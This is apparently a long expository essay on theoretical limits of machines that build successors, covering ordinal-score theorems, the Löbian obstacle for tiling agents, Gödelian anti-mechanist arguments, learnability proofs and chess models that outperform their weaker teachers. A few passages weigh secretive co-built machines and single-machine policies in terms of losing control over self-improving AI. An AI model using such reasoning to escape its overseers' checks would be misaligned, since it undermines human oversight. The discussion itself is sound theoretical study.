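Alexander wanted a mathematical structure that captures what is special about a machine that can write machines like itself. "A program that prints programs" is too weak, because the programs it prints might print nothing. "A program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one level down. He therefore defined notations as the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when everything it prints belongs to the set. The ordinal of a notation is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of everything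 it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Nothing; it stops at once | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on forever | ω |
| P_ω+1 | P_ω | ω + 1 |

P₀ belongs to the set because it prints nothing that could disqualify it. P₁ belongs because P₀ does, P₂ because P₁ does, and P_ω because all the programs it prints belong. A program that prints itself does not belong, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

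One could continue to ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on one step at a time, but it is quicker to notice the pattern and write a program that prints them all. That program has the ordinal ω·2. Similar programs reach ω·3 and ω·4, and someone who notices that pattern can jump to ω². Alexander argues that each new kind of jump takes creativity, pattern-matching and the ability to generalise, which are central to intelligence. No machine can reach every ordinal this way, because a program that printed all the notations would itself be a notation, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

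He therefore gives a machine X a score, |X|, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program that X knows to be a notation. In his idealised setting, a machine knows whatever it would list if told to spend eternity listing everything it knew. A machine is truthful if everything it knows is true.

### Why the parent scores higher

Suppose that a truthful machine X creates a truthful machine Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that |X| > |Y|, as follows:

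1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing every program it knows to be a notation.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. It only has to paste Y's code into a program that simulates machines, and never has to run the result.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
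5. The ordinal of P is the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score.
6. X's score must be greater than the ordinal of every notation that X knows. P is one of these, so X's score is greater than Y's.

If Y creates a machine Z under the same conditions, Z will score lower still. The scores in such a line keep falling, and since no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, the line must end. Alexander compares this with what biologists called the Knight-Darwin Law, the principle that no species can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. Whether or not the score really measures intelligence, there can be no endless line of these idealised machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

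The line of machines may still be very long. A machine with a score of ω could create one with a score of a million, and a million generations might follow. The later machines could also be better at most practical things, because the score doesn't measure speed or skill. Alexander accepts that a child might think much faster than its parent and solve problems better. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, though it would presumably score zero on this scale because it had no knowledge of ordinals.

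The proof also does not use the fact that X created Y. It applies to anyone who knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, including someone who bought or stole Y. If X builds a machine that scores higher than X, and later becomes certain that the machine is truthful, X's score will rise above the machine's. The theorem is therefore about what it takes to be certain that a machine is truthful, and does not show that ability is lost when one machine makes another.

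### How both theorems can be true

In the line of machines constructed above to illustrate Myhill's result, each parent knows its child's code because it writes it, but it does not know that the child is truthful. If it did, it would know that the child's additional axiom was true. That axiom states that the parent's system is consistent, which the parent cannot prove, so it adds the axiom without proof. Alexander's theorem covers only parents that know their children are truthful, so it does not apply to these machines.

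The theorems also use different standards of improvement. Each of Myhill's machines improves on its parent by proving everything the parent proves and more. Alexander ranks machines by ordinals, much as logicians rank formal systems. On the logicians' usual scale, adding a true statement of consistency gives a system new theorems without raising its rank. A machine can therefore prove more than its parent without ranking higher on an ordinal scale.

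Together, the theorems imply that if a machine scores higher than its maker on Alexander's scale, and both are ideal reasoners of his kind, the maker cannot know both the machine's complete code and its truthfulness. A maker who insists on being able to vouch for everything the machine believes must therefore accept a lower-scoring machine.

### The assumptions behind Alexander's theorem

In his 2019 paper, Alexander treats the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code and, if it wants the other to be intelligent, will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. In both of his papers, he allows one exception, for machines that build a child machine together. Whether the theorem limits actual AI systems depends on how many of its assumptions those systems meet.

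The most important assumption is that machines know everything that follows from what they know. Alexander compares this to the frictionless planes of physics. He also cites Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only those he gave them. Turing had called this kind of inference a mistake, because people who know a fact do not automatically know its consequences. Alexander's assumption removes this objection by definition. It describes reasoners with unlimited time, like the observer for whom AlphaZero's training produced almost no new information.

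A neural network's developers do not meet this assumption, even though they have its complete code, including every weight. They cannot work out from those billions of numbers what the network would list if it ran forever, or even whether it will answer a given question correctly.

Alexander also considers a child that learns from the world after its creation. He answers that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, and that someone could tell the parent what they were. The parent would then be ahead again, provided it still knew that the child was truthful. This reply is correct, but it compares the child with a better-informed parent than the one that built it. A child machine that learns of larger ordinals from a mathematics book its parent has never seen may outscore that parent, although it cannot outscore a parent who has read the same book. A network's developers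 have not read most of the text it trained on, and nobody can tell them all of it within a lifetime.

The assumption of known truthfulness fails more clearly. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so the theorem does not cover them. People are not perfectly truthful either. Even if a network never made a mistake, its developers would have no proof of this, because tests could show only that it had answered particular questions correctly.

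Alexander gives most attention to the assumption that there is only one creator. Suppose that two machines build a third together, and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may be confident that the child is truthful, but neither knows all of its code, so the proof fails for both. He therefore suggests that researchers build a variety of machines that can work together. He also suggests that they might allow only one if they are more worried about losing control.

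This loophole depends on secrecy. If every member of a team knows the child's code and knows that the child is truthful, the theorem applies to each of them, whatever the team's size. Even two secretive parents do not fully escape the theorem if a single machine built them both, because that grandparent might be able to work out the grandchild's code and truthfulness. Alexander argues that it would then outscore the grandchild. Allowing only one advanced machine would be an unreliable safeguard, because it could still build children it could not vouch for, as Myhill's machines do.

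Randomness does not help a parent produce a higher-scoring child if the parent must know that the child is truthful. If X picks one of a hundred designs at random and knows that the result will be truthful whichever it picks, it must know that all hundred designs are truthful. X therefore scores higher than each of them. Ashby's method avoids this limit because his machine tries rules that may be bad and waits for the results.

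Ordinary training of a neural network therefore meets only one of the theorem's conditions, access to the code, so the theorem does not show that people cannot train a network more capable than themselves. It could become relevant to machines that reason by proof and build only what they can fully verify.

### The Löbian obstacle

A truthful machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, but Alexander points out that it cannot know that even this copy is truthful. If it did, it would know that it was truthful itself, and the logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that no idealised machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

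In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a related problem for machines that act on their conclusions. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* explains that trust here means a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out the most obvious proof.

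Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

T can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself. For example, if T could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" in T would be reliable, T could also prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove φ. T proves φ exactly when adding "φ is false" leads to a contradiction, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the enlarged system is inconsistent and T proves φ.

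To see how this becomes an obstacle, imagine a machine that runs a chemical plant and acts only when it has proved in T that an action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, and if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
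2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The machine can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove the second step only for actions that T already proves safe, and the argument requires that step for every action the successor might consider. So the machine cannot use this argument to approve a successor of equal logical strength, even though the successor reasons exactly as the machine does.

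A machine that reasons in a formal system T could approve a successor that used a weaker system, if T could prove that everything the weaker system proved was true. But the successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so the machines would lose logical strength with every generation, much as the scores fall in Alexander's lines.

The obstacle does not make the successor dangerous. If the axioms of T are true, both machines are equally reliable. An outside observer who accepts the axioms can see this, but the parent cannot prove it from within T. The obstacle also applies to machines that have limited time and memory to search for proofs, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too.

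### Ways round the obstacle

In the same paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. Engineers usually avoid it by not requiring proof. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems inspired by this idea have replaced the proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, applies Ashby's method to code instead of chess rules by rewriting the code that controls how it works and using outside benchmarks to judge the changes.

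Another way around the obstacle is to reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that do this. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan that looked best before it made its observations. An agent that weighs probabilities can approve a successor because the successor is very likely to do well, just as a firm can hire an accountant without proving that she will never make a mistake. The agent does not need the general guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out, but it has to accept some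 risk that the successor will go wrong.

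## Attempted proofs that machines cannot match human minds

Gödel's theorems limit what a machine can prove about numbers, just as the theorems about successors limit what it can prove about another machine. Several writers have argued that people escape Gödel's limit, so no machine could do everything a human mind can. Others have tried to prove that a machine cannot discover its own limits, or that training a machine to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation. Such an argument shows that machines fall short of people only if it applies to the machines people actually build and does not apply equally to people.

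### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's two incompleteness theorems concern consistent formal systems that can do a certain amount of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first is that every such system has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

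Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number. A statement about what a system can prove then becomes a statement about numbers, which the system can express. He used this to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could check that proof by calculation and so also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is all G claims, G is true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that the system cannot disprove G either.)

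This reasoning is elementary enough for the system to carry out itself. As Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, explains, the proof of the second theorem consists essentially of formalising it inside the system, which therefore proves:

If this system is consistent, then G.

If the system could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent system can do.

### Lucas's argument

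Gödel's discovery and Turing's exact definition of a computing machine were, as Koellner (2018) recounts, the two developments that allowed people to ask precisely whether a mind could be a machine. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought that Gödel's theorem proved it could not. His argument goes as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system.
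2. The arithmetical statements that the machine produces as true are the theorems of that system.
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its own sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person is therefore not that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine that someone proposes.

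Lucas accepted that machines outdo people in many ways and that the question they fail on is rather trivial. He needed only one difference between people and machines for his argument, and he did not conclude that people are better.

An opponent might add G to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine, which has a new unprovable sentence of its own. The opponent might then program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever. But some finite rule has to specify them all, and the machine with that rule has yet another unprovable sentence. Turing had remarked in 1950 that defeating one machine in this way does not defeat all machines at once. Lucas answered that he did not need to defeat them all, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine.

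These replies show that no machine escapes Gödel's theorem by adding axioms, but not that a person can always take the next step. After infinitely many additions, naming the next Gödel sentence requires notations for larger and larger infinite ordinals, like the programs on Alexander's scale, and people have no general method for recognising such notations either.

### Seeing that a system is consistent

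The fourth step has a more basic problem. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To know more than the machine, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. He admitted that no absolute proof of this exists. At best, he wrote, we can say that "the machine is consistent, provided we are".

People have good reasons to trust some systems. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using assumptions that go beyond it. But a machine could use the same assumptions, and nobody has a method that works for every system. Suppose that in 1961 someone had built a machine that used ordinary arithmetic and took Fermat's Last Theorem as an extra axiom. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If it were false, the machine could verify a counterexample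 by calculation and so contradict its own axiom. Anyone who could see that the machine was consistent could therefore have concluded that the theorem was true, more than thirty years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Lucas had no way to know that the theorem was true, so he could not have known that the machine was consistent or that its sentence G was true.

Experts can also be wrong about systems they know well. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a system of logic that he meant as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

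The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects several of Lucas's defences. He said that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so he thought an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people do not believe, for instance, that they live on Mars. But a contradiction can stay hidden, as Frege's did for nine years, and nobody draws absurd conclusions from a contradiction they have not found. Lucas also suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Even if they do, the assumption could be false.

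C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that there are true sentences that people cannot consistently assert either. His example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true, and a machine could print it. This does not show that Lucas has a different kind of mind from his colleagues, and a machine's inability to prove a sentence about itself likewise does not show that it differs in kind from the people who can see that the sentence is true.

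### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing had already given another answer. He said a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems. A machine that sometimes guesses may assert G and be right, just as a person may.

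Lucas considered a version of this idea from the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that if the machine chooses statements at random, it will not resemble an intelligent mind, and if it follows rules, someone can construct a new Gödel sentence for it. Such a sentence does exist, and it would amount to "this machine never permanently accepts this sentence". But to see that it is true, a person would have to know that all the machine's final opinions are correct, which is even harder than knowing that they are consistent.

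Language models do not fit Lucas's second step in any case. The chip that runs a model multiplies and adds according to exact rules, but the model's statements about arithmetic are sometimes false and sometimes contradict each other. They are not the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not restrict them. It does not restrict people who make mistakes either, for the same reason. If Lucas idealises people by ignoring their mistakes, he has to idealise the machine in the same way, and then he again needs to know that the machine is consistent.

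### A machine that cannot know which machine it is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machine they are. Writing down a system's sentence G requires knowing the system's rules in detail. People understand some systems well enough to do this, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician can do might be too complicated for anyone to grasp. In Benacerraf's view, Lucas had therefore shown only that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability or people cannot comprehend any system that does.

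Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the sentence G. They probably could, since writing G down is routine once someone has the rules, but they could know the rules without knowing whether the system was consistent. Benacerraf's suggestion fits well with Reinhardt's theorem that no idealised machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. If people were such machines, they could not recognise a full description of themselves as both accurate and reliable. The logician Timothy Carlson later proved that such a machine can still consistently know that it is some machine or other.

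### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he tried to avoid the problem of recognising consistency by starting from a mathematician's confidence in her own methods. In outline, the argument is:

1. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F exactly captures the methods by which she reaches certain conclusions.
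2. She is certain that these methods lead only to truths, so on this supposition F proves only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. If the supposition is true, F′ also proves only truths.
4. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just derived that sentence from the supposition by her own methods, so F′ should be able to prove it.
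6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods.

Penrose went on to argue that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that the second step leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that the mathematician is a machine. Consider the sentence "my certain methods do not establish this sentence". If her methods established it, they would have established something false. She is certain that they never do that, so she concludes that they do not establish the sentence. But that is what the sentence claims, so her methods have established it after all, which is a contradiction. Chalmers's objection means that no reasoner, human or mechanical, can be certain in Penrose's sense that all its certain methods are sound. People have to trust their methods without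 that certainty, as a machine facing the Löbian obstacle must.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both. The problems he had in mind are about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) discusses this conclusion as Gödel's Disjunctive Thesis.

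If a machine could prove exactly what people can, its theorems would form a formal system, and by the first incompleteness theorem there would be a problem that neither the machine nor people could settle by any method. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that any machine matches the mind. Gödel favoured this view because he believed that human reason can answer every question it can properly ask, but he did not think he had proved it.

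Gödel left open the possibility that some problems are beyond people forever, in which case a machine may be able to match the best human mathematicians completely, with the same limit applying to both. Lucas claimed to have ruled this out. Gödel's thesis concerns an ideal mathematician who makes no mistakes and never runs out of time. David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that an actual person produces only a finite amount of work, which a machine could be programmed to reproduce. Lucas replied that what matters is everything a living person could do, not just what she ends up doing. That is a fair point about the nature of minds, but it leaves open whether a machine could match any work people will ever produce.

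### Whether a machine can discover its own limits

In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Fabio Buono (2026) also applies Gödel's work to Socratic ignorance in machines. He argues that no finite system can originate the theorem that states its own blind spots, although it can understand that theorem if someone communicates it. He concludes that when an AI system describes its fundamental limits, the description must have come from people.

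Buono's systems consist of a finite set of symbols, starting formulas and rules for rewriting one expression as another. One example has two rules for addition, where s(x) means the number after x:

0 + x → x

s(x) + y → s(x + y)

Neither rule applies to a + b if a and b are new symbols for unspecified numbers, because a is neither 0 nor written as the number after something. The system therefore cannot turn a + b into b + a, even though the two are equal for all numbers. Buono calls such expressions frozen. He argues that a system cannot derive that it has frozen expressions, because its rules operate only on expressions, not on the rules themselves. He then uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence that asserts this limit and refers to itself.

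Buono is right about the two-rule system, which cannot express anything about rules. But his theorem covers only systems that can number their own formulas and rules as Gödel did, and these systems can treat their rules as data. Checking whether an expression is frozen only requires going through a finite list of rules and comparing symbols. A system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's construction can do this calculation and prove the result, so it can derive the fact that Buono says it cannot.

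By the reasoning that Detlefsen describes, ordinary arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. It can therefore express one of its own limits and prove that the limit follows from its consistency. It cannot prove that it is consistent, as Gödel showed in 1931.

Buono also wrongly assumes that derivability is decidable, meaning that a computer could always determine whether a system can derive a given statement. He reasons that the computer could list all the derivations. Such a list would eventually include any derivation that exists, but failing to find one so far does not show that none exists. Aaronson (2011) recalls in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that Alonzo Church and Turing proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure sorts statements into the provable, the disprovable and the undecidable. The assumption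 would also contradict Buono's conclusion, because a system that could calculate that G had no proof could use that calculation to prove G.

Buono doubts that his theorem applies directly to language models. A model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, and it may lack the explicit access to its own rules that his conditions require. He answers that a model combined with a proof checker can meet the conditions. But a consistent proof checker that includes arithmetic has an unprovable sentence whether or not a model is attached to it, so we learn nothing about the model from this. He also accepts that people are finite and would have the same limit. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from recognising that it does not know the capital of Mongolia or has made an error in a sum, and experiments are needed to find out whether machines do recognise such things.

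### The cost of learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a different kind of argument. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so that a program for it could exist. They argue that finding such a program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. The data are pairs (s, b) of a situation and a behaviour, drawn from a distribution D that represents what people do. Each situation is a string of n binary digits, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s, out of a larger set B. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

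Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves appropriately in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be appropriate. For example, if 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to exceed that rate by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

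Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². When n is 100, n² steps is 10,000, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that no efficient method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.

They do this by a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples, each consisting of a string x and a digit y that is 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no program of the permitted length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

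Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method. She can apply it to the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. If a perfect program exists, her method should sometimes find one that beats guessing. She runs the method many times, tests each resulting program on new samples, and keeps the best. If the best program beats guessing, she answers that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so no such method can exist.

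van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to substantial parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the proof. D first stands for the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, however, Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any distribution and need not resemble human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those samples, and so would not solve the hard problem.

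The proof works if the method has to succeed on every distribution, but then it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can exploit such regularities, just as Laplace's rule exploits a coin's bias. Convolutional neural networks do this with images.

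Guerzhoy also points out that the mathematics of the proof would stay the same if one replaced human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to label these photographs, but programs have done so since 2012. I see no way to save the original conclusion without a mathematical account of how human behaviour differs from photograph labelling, which van Rooij and colleagues do not provide.

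They might reply that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary function, since people can carry out complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that choosing the hardest cases can make any learning problem impossible. No learner could predict messages encrypted with a random key it never sees, but a person without the key could not predict them either. Repairing the proof would require finding human behaviour that is both impossible to learn and interesting in its own right. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable by learning, and it remains possible that nobody will find a suitable method.

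If the theorem did cover every way of learning human behaviour from examples, it would also rule out things that children do. A baby born in Korea and adopted in Norway grows up speaking like the Norwegians around her, after hearing a limited sample of their speech. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply, surely correctly, that she was born with a brain suited to learning languages. But that means the right starting structure can make human behaviour learnable, and the theorem does not show that engineers cannot find one.

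### What complexity theory says about machines

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, bears on what machines can do. Aaronson explains that an objection to human-like machines has to concern efficiency, because a machine could in principle hold any conversation of limited length by using a table that lists a suitable reply to everything that might have been said so far. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but it shows that such conversations are computable in principle.

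In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The incompleteness theorems do not rule out such a machine, because it could try every string up to that length. But for n = 1,000 there are about 2^1000 strings, and the universe would decay before a computer had checked them all. Gödel wrote that if a machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

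His question is closely related to what computer scientists now call P versus NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check efficiently, such as Sudoku puzzles of any size. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. If they are right, no machine has an efficient method for finding every short proof.

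Aaronson finds no good evidence that people can efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP in general. Mathematicians find some proofs quickly because they recognise patterns in them, and they may never find others. Machines can also find proofs by recognising patterns, and some AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. To show from complexity theory that machines cannot match people, someone would have to identify a task that people do efficiently and prove that no computer can do it efficiently, and nobody has done so.

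## Experiments in which students are trained by weaker teachers

To test whether a machine that learns by imitating people can do better than they do, researchers have trained models, which they call students, on the output of teachers whose ability they had measured. Some students outperformed all their teachers, even though a perfect imitation would have included the teachers' mistakes. The failures of other students help show what success depends on.

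### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used a collection of about a billion chess games from Lichess, a free website that rates players by their results against each other. The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

The models were small, with 50 million weights each. They learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games, which list the moves and the result. Nobody gave them the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The researchers measured each model's strength over 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three levels, rated roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

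The results depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output more often when it is lower. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it had learned from.

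### Why low temperature matters

Transcendence is the case in which a model trained to imitate several experts outperforms the best of them. Zhang and colleagues define it formally for k experts. In a situation x, such as a chess position, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Every answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward, over the test situations, of anyone who answers with the probabilities f. A model f̂ achieves transcendence if

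R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

Suppose that each expert is equally likely to have supplied any example in the data. A perfect imitator then gives every answer the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̂(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

Even with unlimited data, a perfect imitator's average reward is only the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

Lowering the temperature changes the model's answers without further training. In the usual formula, an answer with original probability q gets a new probability proportional to q^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

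Take three players who each find the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise make a blunder. Each player has a different blunder.

| | Best move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third player | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average (temperature 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average at temperature 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
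| Average as temperature approaches 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always picks the most likely move from the average of the three players' choices is always right, although each player is right only 40% of the time. The best move ranks first because it is the only move on which the players agree, so the effect amounts to a majority vote. Low temperature would not help a model of a single player, because that player's most likely move is the blunder.

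If all three players share one blunder, the average gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and the blunder 0.6. The same rule then always picks the blunder, so the model plays worse than any of the three players.

Repeated training on majority answers can preserve such an error. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses a model that answers a question many times and trains itself to agree with its most common answer. If the model starts by giving one wrong answer at least 75% of the time, and each round uses 32 attempts, it has at least a 98% chance of keeping that answer through ten rounds. The result applies to a model that trains on one question alone. Training on many questions together can correct the error, because learning from one question may change the answer to another.

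A student can surpass a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a player knows the best move in every position but sometimes picks a move by chance. The best move is still the player's most likely choice, so a low-temperature imitator plays perfectly. Experts can also have different strengths. Suppose one of five experts knows the best of ten possible moves and the other four choose at random. Averaging their choices gives the best move a probability of 0.28 and every other move 0.08, so the expert who knows the answer determines which move is most likely.

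### How far the chess result goes

The improvement came mainly from a few positions in each game. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the moves of the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

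The researchers suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because the players it learned from made mistakes that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves in the games capped at 1500 were less varied than those in the other two sets. However, players also choose similar moves when they agree on good ones, so this does not prove that they shared mistakes. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so another possible explanation is that small networks trained on bare move lists cannot play much better than that.

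The successful models exceeded each of their sources, but they may not have exceeded all of them combined. A thousand players rated below 1000 might also reach 1500 as a team if they voted independently on every move, but the experiment did not test this. The model still has a practical advantage, because people can seldom vote on every step of their work. When many players did team up online against Kasparov, they lost.

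Winning games is evidence of capability, but only indirect evidence of understanding. Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the records, so the models must have learned something that carries over to new positions. But nobody tested whether the models could explain why a move was good or predict which change to the position would make that move bad. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors does not show that a model can produce novel solutions beyond those of human experts.

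### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describes three ways a model can surpass a group of experts. In denoising, the model removes errors. In selection, it draws on the right expert for each question. In generalisation, it combines facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could.

The researchers tested all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, such as a person and a country. They took its structure from real data but made up the names, so that a model could not have learned the facts earlier. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about the graph. When an expert did not know a fact, the program replaced one of the names in it with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different country.

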